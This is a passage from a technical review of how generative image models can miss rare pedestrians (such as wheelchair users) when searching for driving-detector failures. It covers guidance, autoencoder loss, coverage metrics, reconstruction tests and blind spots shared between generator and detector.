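Suppose the request is "pedestrian", and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.99 for a person on foot but 0.6 for a person in a wheelchair. With s = 5, guidance makes wheelchair users about 12 times rarer relative to people on foot, because (0.99/0.6)⁵ is about 12. With s = 10, they become about 150 times rarer. Actual samplers follow this formula only approximately. Classifier-free guidance, which many text-to-image models use, exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the instruction, and it also tends to favour typical examples.

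Images that are hard for a classifier to recognise as pedestrians are also ones that a detector might miss, so strong guidance can remove the images the search is meant to find. Singh and colleagues reverse the classifier's influence to obtain rarer images, but the images become less realistic as the reversed influence gets stronger.

Truncation instead restricts the latent vectors, usually to those near the centre of the distribution, where GAN images tend to look best. Suppose a generator draws a wheelchair user only when one latent number exceeds 2.65, which happens in 0.4% of ordinary samples. If the engineers limit every number to between −2 and 2, the generator can no longer draw wheelchair users. The limits that Maryam and colleagues placed on latent vectors could have the same effect. A record of a search should therefore include the guidance strength and any truncation, since the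 same trained generator can have quite different coverage under different settings.

### Small objects and the autoencoder

Many diffusion models are trained on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, often with one cell for every 8 × 8 block of pixels. The diffusion model learns to generate such grids, and the decoder turns them back into images. The diffusion model is therefore not trained on anything that the compression removes from the images.

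Small objects are the most likely to be lost or distorted. *GRACE* (2026), a method for stronger compression in video generation, often lost or broke up distant faces, text on signs and thin structures, while the overall scene and its motion stayed intact. The effect was weaker at higher resolution. *TokBench* (2025) tested how well autoencoders preserve text and faces, and found that modern ones still reproduce fine detail poorly, especially at small sizes.

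This loss can affect what another model learns from the images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) passed ordinary photographs through three widely used autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 37% when the test photographs kept only their fine detail.

Published figures for driving images mostly use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared error over all pixels. A higher PSNR means a closer copy. *MagicDrive-V2* (2024) compared three autoencoders on two nuScenes recordings at 224 × 400 pixels and measured 27.7, 30.4 and 34.4 decibels for single images. The best autoencoder fell to about 31 decibels on short video clips. *DriveTok* (2026) lists 23.1 to 27.9 decibels for several methods that compress nuScenes images at 256 × 256 pixels.

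None of these averages shows whether a distant pedestrian is still in the image. A nuScenes image is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, so a pedestrian 60 pixels tall in the original is only about 15 pixels tall at 224 × 400, or about two cells of the compressed grid. A person 6 pixels wide at that reduced size occupies 0.1% of the image. If the autoencoder with a PSNR of 34.4 replaced this person with background, leaving an error of 50 grey levels out of 255 in those pixels, the PSNR would fall only to 34.0.

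When testing a pedestrian detector, engineers should pass real images through the autoencoder alone and check whether small pedestrians remain. If the pedestrians disappear, a better latent vector won't restore them, and the generator needs a higher resolution or a different autoencoder.

Difficulty with dark scenes is another weakness that an average could hide. *MagicDrive* (2023), an earlier street-view generator trained on nuScenes, produced night scenes that were brighter than real ones. The paper suggests that diffusion models have difficulty making very dark images. The two camera-only detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested did much worse at night, so a search using overly bright night scenes might miss failures that real darkness would cause.

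### When "cannot produce" means "almost never produces"

An autoencoder that erases small pedestrians sets a hard limit on the images a generator can produce, and a GAN's latent space usually sets another. Huang and colleagues' generator starts from 64 random numbers, while a 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values. Its possible outputs form a thin surface within the space of all images, and most real photographs lie at least slightly off that surface.

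Diffusion models are different because their latent vector, the starting noise, has as many numbers as the image or compressed grid they generate. Some samplers add no further noise, so each latent vector leads to exactly one result. Engineers can run such a sampler backwards to find the latent vector for a given image, with small numerical errors. Almost any image the decoder can output therefore has a latent vector, including an image of a person lying on the road, even though no such person appears in the invented company's data.

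Having a latent vector does not make an image likely. For a reversible function g with x = g(z), the probability density of the image is

q(x) = φ(z) / |det J(z)|

where φ is the density of the Gaussian noise and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of g. The density can be low because z is an unusual noise vector, or because g spreads the neighbourhood of z over a large region of image space. The second case is easy to overlook, because the vector itself can look quite ordinary.

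Asking how likely a diffusion model is to produce an event under the search's instructions and settings is therefore often more useful than asking whether it can.

### Why Gaussian noise gives thin tails

Some quantities, such as rainfall and wildfire size, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but more common than under a normal distribution. If the chance of exceeding t is proportional to 1/t², doubling t makes that chance four times smaller. Under a normal distribution, doubling t from four to eight standard deviations makes it about 50 billion times smaller.

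*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that no function with a finite Lipschitz constant can turn light-tailed noise, such as Gaussian noise, into a heavy-tailed output. A variable X is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(λ‖X‖) is infinite for every λ > 0. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then ‖g(z)‖ ≤ ‖g(0)‖ + L‖z‖, so the average of exp(λ‖g(z)‖) is at most exp(λ‖g(0)‖) times the average of exp(λL‖z‖). When z is light-tailed, the average of exp(λL‖z‖) is finite for small enough λ, so g(z) cannot be heavy-tailed.

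The theorem applies widely. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out that networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions have finite Lipschitz constants. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the argument to diffusion samplers and gives a bound for Gaussian noise:

P(|ψ(g(z)) − m| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²))

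Here ψ is any measurement of the output that changes no faster than the output itself, and m is its central value. For ψ to differ from m by t, the noise must move at least t/L, which is extremely unlikely for Gaussian noise when t/L is large.

Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise makes the cut-off even sharper. *Pareto GAN* (2021) trained a GAN with uniform noise on data from two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, and every value the GAN generated lay between −15 and 15. A large enough L can postpone the problem. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) derived exact functions from Gaussian noise to several heavy-tailed distributions and found that their steepness grew rapidly in the tails, where a network would have to learn it from few examples.

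The theorem can't establish that an image generator leaves out a particular kind of person. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so images cannot be heavy-tailed. A wheelchair user is rare but not extreme in the theorem's sense, because no measurement has to be very large. The theorem matters more for generators that output speeds, distances or rainfall.

### Heavy-tailed noise and repair after training

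If Gaussian noise produces thin tails, heavy-tailed noise might fix the problem. Shariatian and colleagues (2025) built a diffusion model, DLPM, on this idea and reported that it improved tail coverage and handled imbalanced classes better. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* disputes both claims.

In the test on the 20 rarest classes, DLPM and t-EDM, another model with heavy-tailed noise, did far worse than the standard diffusion model.

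| Generator | Noise | Accepted rare images | Share of the real count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | Gaussian | 40 | 56.3% |
| Same network, no added noise during sampling | Gaussian | 33 | 46.5% |
| Linear flow | Gaussian | 15 | 21.1% |
| DLPM | Heavy-tailed | 8 | 11.3% |
| t-EDM | Heavy-tailed | 4 | 5.6% |

The gap between 40 and 8 is harder to attribute to chance than the gap between 40 and 33, which could easily be chance. Still, one training run of each small network is not enough to tell how large generators would behave. The linear flow's low count also shows that Gaussian noise does not guarantee a good result.

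On numerical data, Cherkaoui and colleagues found that which model did better depended on the amount of training data and the number of dimensions. With up to 1,000 training examples, the Gaussian model matched the overall distribution better than DLPM in 5, 30 and 50 dimensions. With 10,000 examples, DLPM was better in 5 and 30 dimensions but still worse in 50. Their explanation is that heavy-tailed noise gives sampling a better starting point but makes the steps from noise to data harder to learn, and that errors in those steps accumulate.

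The researchers also ran the heavy-tailed models with every network parameter set to zero. On synthetic data in 150 dimensions, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tails as the zeroed version. Its extreme values came mainly from the noise and the sampling procedure, so good tail coverage did not mean that the model had learned what extreme cases looked like. The researchers could not reproduce the original ranking of DLPM with either their own implementation or the original authors' code.

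*Radial Tail Repair*, by the same three researchers (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026), proposes correcting a trained generator's output without changing the generator. The method treats each output as a point with a distance from the centre and a direction. It compares the distances in 5,000 real and 5,000 generated examples and finds a threshold u beyond which distance and direction are roughly independent. It then moves generated points that lie beyond u further out, until extreme distances are as common as in the real data. For example, if equal shares of the real and generated points lie beyond u, and the chance of exceeding a distance r falls as 1/r² in the real data but as 1/r⁴ in the output, a generated point at 3u moves to 9u.

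The correction made extreme values much more accurate on synthetic data and hourly rainfall, with only 5,000 real examples. On wildfire sizes, it sometimes overcorrected the most extreme values. No independent group has confirmed these results yet, and the experiments did not include images.

The method moves a point outwards without changing its direction, so it cannot add a kind of event that the generator never produces. Applied to pixels, it would mostly increase an image's contrast and would not put a standing person in a wheelchair. The invented company therefore has little reason to expect either remedy to restore its missing pedestrians. Recording more wheelchair users would address the shortage directly.

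### Training on generated images

Companies sometimes add generated images to their training data, often to make up for a shortage of rare events. If they then train the next generator on those images, it can lose even more of the original data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on the output of earlier models. They found that the tails of the original distribution disappear first, and that the output later narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. They attributed this to chance omissions in any finite sample and to errors in the models and their training.

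Chance alone can remove a rare event from the data. Suppose the invented company replaces its 750 recordings with 750 generated ones, using a generator that reproduces every frequency perfectly. On average, three of the new recordings would include wheelchair users, but there is about a 5% chance that none would. If the company trains a new generator on the result and repeats the process, the chance that wheelchair users have disappeared after five rounds is about 39%. Later generators cannot then learn them from the data. If every generator produces wheelchair users half as often as they appear in its training data, the chance that they have disappeared after five rounds rises to about 94%.

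Models trained on generated data deteriorate much less when their training data also includes real data. Shumailov and colleagues found this with a language model when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested two methods, one in which generated data replaced the old data and one in which it was added to the old data. In a simple statistical model, the error grew steadily with each replacement but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. Their experiments with generators of text, molecules and images showed the same pattern.

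Some rare events can become rarer even when the average error is limited. Suppose the invented company keeps its 750 real recordings and adds 750 generated ones in each round. Wheelchair users again appear half as often in the generated recordings as in the training data. The three real recordings of wheelchair users remain, but after five rounds the expected share of such recordings has fallen from 0.4% to about 0.18%. The next generator, with the same bias, would show wheelchair users in about 0.09% of its output.

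Collapse may also involve copying. Shen and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2025), who link collapse to a shift from producing new images to memorising training images as the training data becomes less varied. A company that trains generators repeatedly should therefore label every generated image and count the rare events in its real recordings separately. Otherwise, it could have thousands of generated images of wheelchair users without noticing that they all derive from three recordings.

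## Measuring which real images the generator can produce

The causes of mode dropping suggest what a generator may have lost, but to find out what a particular generator has lost, an auditor has to compare its output with real photographs. This section starts with counting objects, because that comparison takes the least effort and is the easiest to explain. It then covers measures that need no object labels, and finally a test of whether the generator can reproduce individual photographs.

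### Comparing how often each object appears

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. They labelled both sets with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, and calculated the average area each class occupied in each set. To see how much difference chance alone would cause, they compared two random samples of real photographs and found only small differences.

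"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" examined three GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real frequencies of those objects but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A single score for the overall difference in object areas fell from 428.4 for WGAN-GP to 22.6 for StyleGAN. An auditor who saw only StyleGAN's score would not have known that it generated too few people.

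A fourth GAN, trained on photographs of churches, left out people, cars and fences. People were more common than fountains in the training photographs, yet the generator left people out more, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Counting examples in the training data therefore doesn't replace measuring the generator's output.

When Bau and colleagues had the church generator copy photographs with large human figures in them, it drew the scenes without the people and left no smears or noise in their place. The bedroom generator, given a dining room to copy, turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. This kind of error could easily be overlooked in a search for pedestrian-detection failures, because an empty street looks realistic.

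The invented company can make the same comparison with the entries on its coverage list. It should count the images that contain each entry instead of measuring area, because a distant pedestrian occupies very few pixels. Its generator also needs a sentence and a layout map as input, so the engineers should take these from real images and generate one image for each real image. Otherwise the counts would mostly reflect what the engineers chose to ask for.

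Wheelchair users appear in 0.4% of the training images, so 10,000 images from a faithful generator should contain about 40, give or take 6. If the engineers found only 12, they could be confident that the generator draws wheelchair users too rarely. A sample of 1,000 would be too small. A faithful generator would draw about 4 wheelchair users and one that drew them half as often would draw about 2, a difference too small to tell the two apart reliably.

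The program that labels the images must be able to recognise the entry. A labeller trained on the ten nuScenes detection classes would label no wheelchair users in either set, so the sets would appear to match perfectly. The real images must also contain the entry. Comparing the output with the training data could not reveal that people lying on the road are missing from the output, because the training data contain none.

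### Nearest-neighbour recall and coverage

Two pedestrians with the same label can look very different. To compare images without labels, researchers pass them through a feature network, usually one trained for image recognition, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images should get similar lists, so researchers use the distance between two lists to measure how different the images are.

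The most common score of this kind, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares only the mean and covariance of the two sets of lists. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) calculated the FID between 10,000 real photographs and the full training set of about 1.2 million from which they came. The result was 4.13, which would normally count as very good for a generator, even though the sample contained less than 1% of the photographs.

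*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed separate scores for realism and variety. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defined recall, the score for variety, as the probability that a random real image falls within the support of the generator's distribution, which is roughly the range of images it can produce. Since nobody can observe the support directly, the usual method draws a ball around each generated image, large enough to reach its kth nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as within the support if it lies in any of these balls.

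Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, pointed out that one strange generated image, far from all the others, gets a huge ball that may contain many real images. Their alternative, coverage, draws the balls around the real images instead. With real images x₁ to x_N and generated images yⱼ, the two formulas are

recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ ρ(yⱼ) for some j]

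coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ ρ(xᵢ) for some j]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the distance from an image to its kth nearest neighbour in its own set.

A small example shows how generous these scores can be. Suppose a single number describes each image. Five real images of people on foot lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a sixth, of a wheelchair user, lies at 12. The generator made six images of people on foot, at 2.5, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. With k = 2, the coverage balls are as follows.

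| Real image | ρ | Ball | Generated images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| 12 (wheelchair user) | 8 | 4 to 20 | 4.3 to 4.7 |

Every real image's ball contains a generated image, so coverage is 100%, and two generated images would have been enough. The image of the wheelchair user has the largest ball because no other real image is nearby, so an image of somebody on foot "covers" it. Rare images, which the auditor most wants to know about, are therefore the easiest to cover by accident. Recall is 4 out of 6, but only because the isolated generated image at 2.5 has a ball from 0.6 to 4.4, which contains four real images.

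A coverage score should also be compared with the score a perfect generator would get. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real. With two large sets of equal size from the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. That gives 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5. Vashist and colleagues measured 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for a recent generator that makes each image in one step. Coverage therefore did not distinguish this generator from a perfect one, although its recall was lower than that of a sample of real photographs.

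In harsher tests from the same paper, two visibly different sets of five points, each arranged as a pentagon, received perfect scores for recall and coverage. When the researchers compared 5,000 photographs with increasingly degraded copies, neither score fell below 0.99.

Their alternative averages the distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Like any average, it can hide rare images, but the individual distances are useful. An auditor can sort the real images by distance and look at the worst ones. In the small example the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 7.3, and the wheelchair user has the largest. Unusual images are far from real images as well as generated ones, so it helps to also measure each image's distance to its nearest neighbor in a second, equally large set of real photographs and compare the two.

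### Using each generated image only once

*CADMA* (2026) addresses the problem that a few generated images can cover many real ones. It draws balls around the real images, as coverage does, but caps each radius at the average. It then finds the largest number of real images that can be paired with generated images inside their balls, using each image at most once. The capacity-aware coverage is that number divided by N.

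In the small example, the average radius is 2.5, so the wheelchair user's ball shrinks to 9.5–14.5 and is empty. The generated image at 2.5 can pair with only one of the first three real images. Two images from the cluster near 4.5 can pair with the real images at 4 and 5, and the other three in that cluster can't be paired. That makes three pairs, so the score falls from 100% to 50%.

CADMA also reports two diagnostic scores, using their names more narrowly than the rest of the literature does. Its "mode dropping" score is the share of real images that have a generated image in their ball but no partner, which is 2 out of 6 here. Its "mode collapse" score is the number of surplus generated images inside the balls, 3 here, also divided by N. The wheelchair user's ball is empty, so that image doesn't contribute to the "mode dropping" score. That score can even fall when a kind of image disappears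 completely, so an auditor looking for missing events should use the capacity-aware coverage and a list of the empty balls.

The paper tested the scores on data for which the right answer was known. In one test, both sets started with real photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers then gradually replaced nine kinds in the second set with more of the tenth, so the correct score fell in a straight line from 1 towards 0.1. Over four such tests, capacity-aware coverage differed from the correct value by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for coverage and 0.213 for recall. The closest competitor, Clipped Coverage, had an average error of 0.035 and did slightly better than capacity-aware coverage in one test.

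Those results come from the method's own developers, and every kind of image in the tests made up at least a tenth of the real set. Wheelchair users are far rarer. By default, CADMA uses each image's 70 nearest neighbours (k = 70), so if a set contains only a few wheelchair users, most of the neighbours of each must be images of something else. The limit on the radius helps, but the tests do not show whether it helps enough for such a rare group.

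The choice of score can change which generator looks best. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) lists coverage for six generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. StyleGAN-XL had the highest coverage, at 0.96, and the diffusion model LDM had 0.93. In CADMA's tests, LDM scored higher, with 0.757 against 0.571 for StyleGAN-XL. The two papers may have used different settings, so the reversed order is more informative than the size of the drop in scores.

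A higher score doesn't always mean that more kinds of image are present. With strong guidance, the capacity-aware coverage of one diffusion model, DiT-XL-2, rose from 0.786 to 0.826, while its "mode collapse" score more than tripled. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) found that, in the same type of model, guidance added generated images only near real images that already had some nearby. The auditor should therefore check the uncovered images separately whenever a change of settings improves the overall score.

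### How far to trust the scores

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of scores for realism and variety on simple artificial data and concluded that all of them were flawed. Coverage met 13 of the 30 criteria for variety scores, and no other variety score met more. Recall met 9. They advise against using any of the scores to judge how good a generator is in absolute terms, rather than compared with another generator. An audit needs an absolute judgement because the company has only one generator and wants to know what it leaves out.

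One failed check, especially relevant to pedestrians, used real and generated data that differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others. None of the variety scores registered the difference properly. Räisä and colleagues suggest that the other dimensions obscure it. A feature network may describe an image with 1,024 numbers. If these were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random images would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of five standard deviations in one of the numbers adds only 25. If the difference between a standing person and a wheelchair user affects only a few of the numbers, it may barely change the distance.

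Salvy and colleagues developed Clipped Coverage in response to the criticism. It counts the generated images in each real image's ball, up to a maximum of k, and divides by k. It then averages these values and corrects the average so that a score of 0.8 means the generated set covers the real images as well as a mixture of 80% real images and 20% noise would. Clipped Coverage met 14 of the 30 criteria in the position paper's checks. Its developers dispute some of the failures, such as a score of 0.947 where the check required at least 0.95, but it also failed the check with a single differing dimension.

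Even a perfectly calibrated score may not show that rare events are missing. If the invented company's generator stopped producing wheelchair users, 0.4% of the real images would become uncovered, and the score would fall by about 0.004. The standard deviation of Clipped Coverage in its developers' tests was just under 0.01 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, so random variation would hide the drop.

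These scores can still reveal large losses. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took another approach, measuring how many real images could be retrieved using generated ones. It reports that no current model exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data.

All of these measures depend on the feature network, and most such networks were trained on general photographs in which the main object fills much of the picture. The company can test whether its network registers pedestrians by editing them out of some real images and measuring how far each image moves in feature space. If erasing a person moves the image by less than the radius of its ball, coverage cannot detect a generator that leaves such people out. Calculating the scores on crops around each pedestrian would give the person more weight. If the company used the detector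 itself as the feature network, the features might not register the people the detector misses.

### Reproducing individual photographs

Reconstruction starts from a real photograph x and looks for the latent vector whose output is most similar:

z* = argmin over z of ℓ(G(z), x)

where ℓ measures the difference between two images. If the best copy is close enough, the image is in the generator's range for the purposes of the test. If it isn't, either the generator cannot produce the image or the search for z* failed.

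Bau and colleagues tested their search on 100 images that the generator had made, so it could certainly produce a perfect copy of each. For a GAN with 15 layers, adjusting z step by step could not recover these images, and training a second network to guess z worked only slightly better. With either method, a poor copy of a real photograph would not have shown whether the generator could produce that photograph.

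They avoided this problem by splitting the generator into early and late layers and searching for the best input to the late layers alone. The late layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce a photograph, the whole generator cannot either. On the generator's own images, this search succeeded almost perfectly, with a correlation above 99%, so it was unlikely to be the cause of large errors on real photographs. But the late layers may reproduce a photograph that the whole generator cannot, because the early layers never supply the required input. To show that the whole generator can produce an image, the auditor needs to find a z that produces it.

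A diffusion model poses the opposite problem. Nearly every image that its decoder can output has a latent vector, so an unrestricted reconstruction would succeed even on images that the generator would almost never produce. The reconstruction should therefore use the same kinds of instruction, the same guidance strength and the same limits on latent vectors as the search for failures.

The latent vector also needs checking. If the compressed grid has 28 × 50 cells with four numbers in each, the latent vector has 5,600 numbers. For Gaussian noise, the sum of their squares averages 5,600, with a standard deviation of about 106. A vector with a sum of 7,000 is about 13 standard deviations above the average, and ordinary sampling would never produce it. Even a vector with a normal sum could be one that sampling would almost never produce, for example if its numbers trace the outline of the person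 in the photograph.

The auditor must also decide how close a copy has to be to the original. The tolerance should apply to the area around each pedestrian, because an average over the whole image can hide the loss of a distant one. The detector should also respond the same way to the original and the copy. If it detects the real pedestrian with a confidence of 0.55 and the copied one with 0.95, the copy may look right to a person but has lost whatever made the original difficult to detect.

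Agreement between the detector's responses to the original and the copy isn't enough to show that the generator reproduced the original. The detector may give the same high confidence to a wheelchair user and to a copy in which that person is standing. Worse, if the detector misses a pedestrian in the original and the generator erases that pedestrian from the copy, it draws no box in either image, and the responses agree perfectly. Someone who knows where the pedestrians are in the original has to check that they are still in the copy.

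### The invented audit's reproduction rate

The invented company takes 2,000 images from ordinary driving in its city, each from a different trip, and trains neither model on them. It counts an image as reproduced if two conditions hold for every pedestrian in it. A reviewer must find the same kind of person in the same posture and equally visible, and the detector's confidence must differ by no more than 0.1 and stay on the same side of 0.5. The engineers chose 0.1 because the confidence often varies by about that much between consecutive frames of real video. A looser tolerance would raise the reproduction rate, so the company records the tolerance with the result.

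The generator reproduces 1,900 of the 2,000 images, so the reproduction rate is e = 0.95. The 95% margin of sampling error is about plus or minus one percentage point.

The estimate e is slightly too low because the procedure sometimes fails to reconstruct images that the generator can produce. When the engineers ran the same procedure on 500 of the generator's own images, it recovered 495, or 99%. If it works equally well on real photographs, the generator can produce about 0.95/0.99, or 96%, of them, and about 19 of the 100 failures are due to the procedure. Real photographs are probably harder to reconstruct than generated images, so the true share could be higher than 96%. The company keeps 0.95 as the cautious figure.

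The reproduction rate describes the generator's range and not how often each image comes out, so the company needs the class counts as well.

The 0.95 figure also doesn't apply to events that the 2,000 images don't contain. An event that occurs in about 3 of every 2,000 images, or roughly 1 in 700, has a 5% chance of being absent from all 2,000, and that chance rises quickly for rarer events. By the rule of three, if n independent observations contain no example of something, its frequency is probably below 3/n.

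| How often the event occurs | Chance that 2,000 images contain none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 700 | 6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

The images must also be independent, so each comes from a different trip. If 40 frames came from each of 50 recordings instead, the threshold could be as high as 3/50, or about 1 in 17.

Even when a rare event appears in the sample, it hardly affects e. If wheelchair users appear in two of the 2,000 images, e differs by only 0.001 between a generator that reproduces both images and one that reproduces neither.

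To measure how well the generator reproduces images of wheelchair users, the company has to collect such images deliberately and calculate a separate reproduction rate. If the generator reproduces all of 60 images, each of a different wheelchair user, the rule of three suggests that it fails on fewer than 5% of such images. The company would need a similar set for people lying on the road and for every other rare entry that matters. The detector also handles most of the 2,000 ordinary images correctly, and the generator may reproduce a much smaller share of the images that the detector gets wrong.

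## Testing whether generator and detector share blind spots

The invented company trained its detector and generator on the same 750 recordings, so the generator may be unable to reproduce the images that the detector gets wrong. If the detector misses a situation and the generator cannot produce it for the same reason, the two models share a blind spot, and searching with that generator cannot find the failures there.

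### How one dataset leaves two matching gaps

The simplest cause of a shared blind spot is a shortage of images. The company, for example, had only three recordings of wheelchair users. A more faithful generator doesn't solve this. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a faithful generator reproduces any bias and underrepresentation in its training data.

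*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. When a truck carries large trees, the branches hide it almost completely from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of the company's driving data contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the 99 labelled examples in a test set, or about one truck. The generator also had difficulty with rare objects. Training on general driving data did not guarantee reliable control over them, so the researchers trained it further on the few clips they had. Adding 500 generated clips to the detector's training data then raised its recall on these trucks to 69.7%.

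The detector's problem was therefore mostly a lack of examples of such trucks. The paper doesn't report how often the generator failed to draw one before its extra training, so the case doesn't show how closely the generator's gap matched the detector's. But a search of the original generator's images for detector failures would probably have turned up few of these trucks.

Labels can give a generator and a detector the same gaps even when the images are available. *DrivePTS* (2026), a street-scene generator, takes its layouts as coloured boxes for the ten nuScenes detection classes. A standard nuScenes detector learns the same ten classes. Wheelchair users have no class of their own among them, so both models treat them as background.

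Automatic labelling can make this worse. Cheng and colleagues used a perception model to produce the boxes for their generator's training data, and used perception models' detections to select clips with dense and varied traffic. Objects that these models miss get no boxes, and clips full of them are less likely to be selected.

Two models can also share a blind spot because they use the same pretrained image encoder, a kind of feature network. *M4World* uses the encoder SigLIP 2 to describe each object's appearance to the generator, and Zeng and Dong list several driving models that align their internal representations with those of pretrained vision models. Suppose an encoder gives almost the same numbers for a kneeling person and a full rubbish bag. A detector built on it will have trouble telling them apart, and a generator that relies on it will have trouble drawing one rather than the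 other. This could happen even if the two models learned from different driving recordings.

Filtering generated images can create a shared blind spot where there was none. Generators sometimes draw objects badly, so engineers may automatically discard images in which a detector doesn't find what the layout map specified. This removes badly drawn pedestrians, but also well-drawn ones that the detector missed. If the detector under test does the filtering, the search cannot find any of its misses. A second detector trained on the same data is only somewhat better. If it shares 70% of the first detector's misses, it removes 700 of every 1,000 that the search could have found.

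Other kinds of filter have gaps too. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image editor to insert objects into driving scenes to make training data. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then locates each new object so that a program can fit a box to it. The edit is kept only if it passes automatic checks of the geometry and the changed pixels. This avoids using the detector to filter the images, but an object that the vision-language model cannot locate would presumably be lost too. Whatever the filter, the company should keep the discarded images and have people check a random sample for genuine misses.

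### Scoring generated images with a detector

Researchers often evaluate driving generators by giving them layouts from the nuScenes validation set, running a detector on the resulting images, and comparing the detector's boxes with the layouts. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the detector finds more of the requested objects with fewer false alarms. With BEVFormer as the detector, *MagicDrive-V2* scored 18.17 out of 100, compared with 11.86 for its predecessor.

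Newer work continues the practice. DrivePTS uses the detector BEVFusion, and *OmniDrive* (2026) uses BEVFormer. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the trained MagicDrive-V2 network and measures "3D realism" by a detector's mAP on the generated videos. All of these generators learned from the 700 nuScenes training scenes. The *MagicDrive* paper states that the models it used for scoring were also trained on the nuScenes training set.

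Scoring a generator by how many of the requested objects a detector finds favors images that the detector handles well. Suppose the layouts ask for 100 pedestrians, of whom 90 are easy to detect and 10 are hard. In real photographs, the detector finds 85 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones, 88 in total. A perfect generator would also score 88. A generator that turned every hard pedestrian into an easy one would score about 94. If engineers keep whichever version of the generator scores highest, they may select one that no longer produces hard pedestrians.

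Current generators score too low for this to be the main effect. *PerLDiff* (2024) lists a BEVFusion score of 35.54 on real validation images, 12.30 on MagicDrive's images and 15.24 on its own. With a gap that large, most of any improvement probably comes from drawing objects better. The risk grows as the scores approach those for real images. The low scores also make a miss on a generated image weak evidence against the detector until a person has checked the image, which is one reason engineers want automatic filters.

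A judge with different training data can make the evaluation less circular. Cheng and colleagues took a crop of each requested object and used a vision-language model to check whether it belonged to the right category. The crops passed 95.4% of the time for real videos, 90.6% for *M4World* and 82.6% for MagicDrive-V2. But they used only crops whose shorter side was more than 100 pixels, which excludes distant pedestrians. In the invented audit, a miss can involve a pedestrian only 60 pixels tall.

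### Coincident failures in separately written software

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, some projects had several teams write the same program separately and then compared the outputs, usually by majority vote. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on one million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if versions with those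 failure rates had failed independently.

Some of the students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. More than one program checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero but not for an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents and also found more coincident failures than independence would predict, 429 rather than about 115.

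Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why keeping the teams apart is not enough. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

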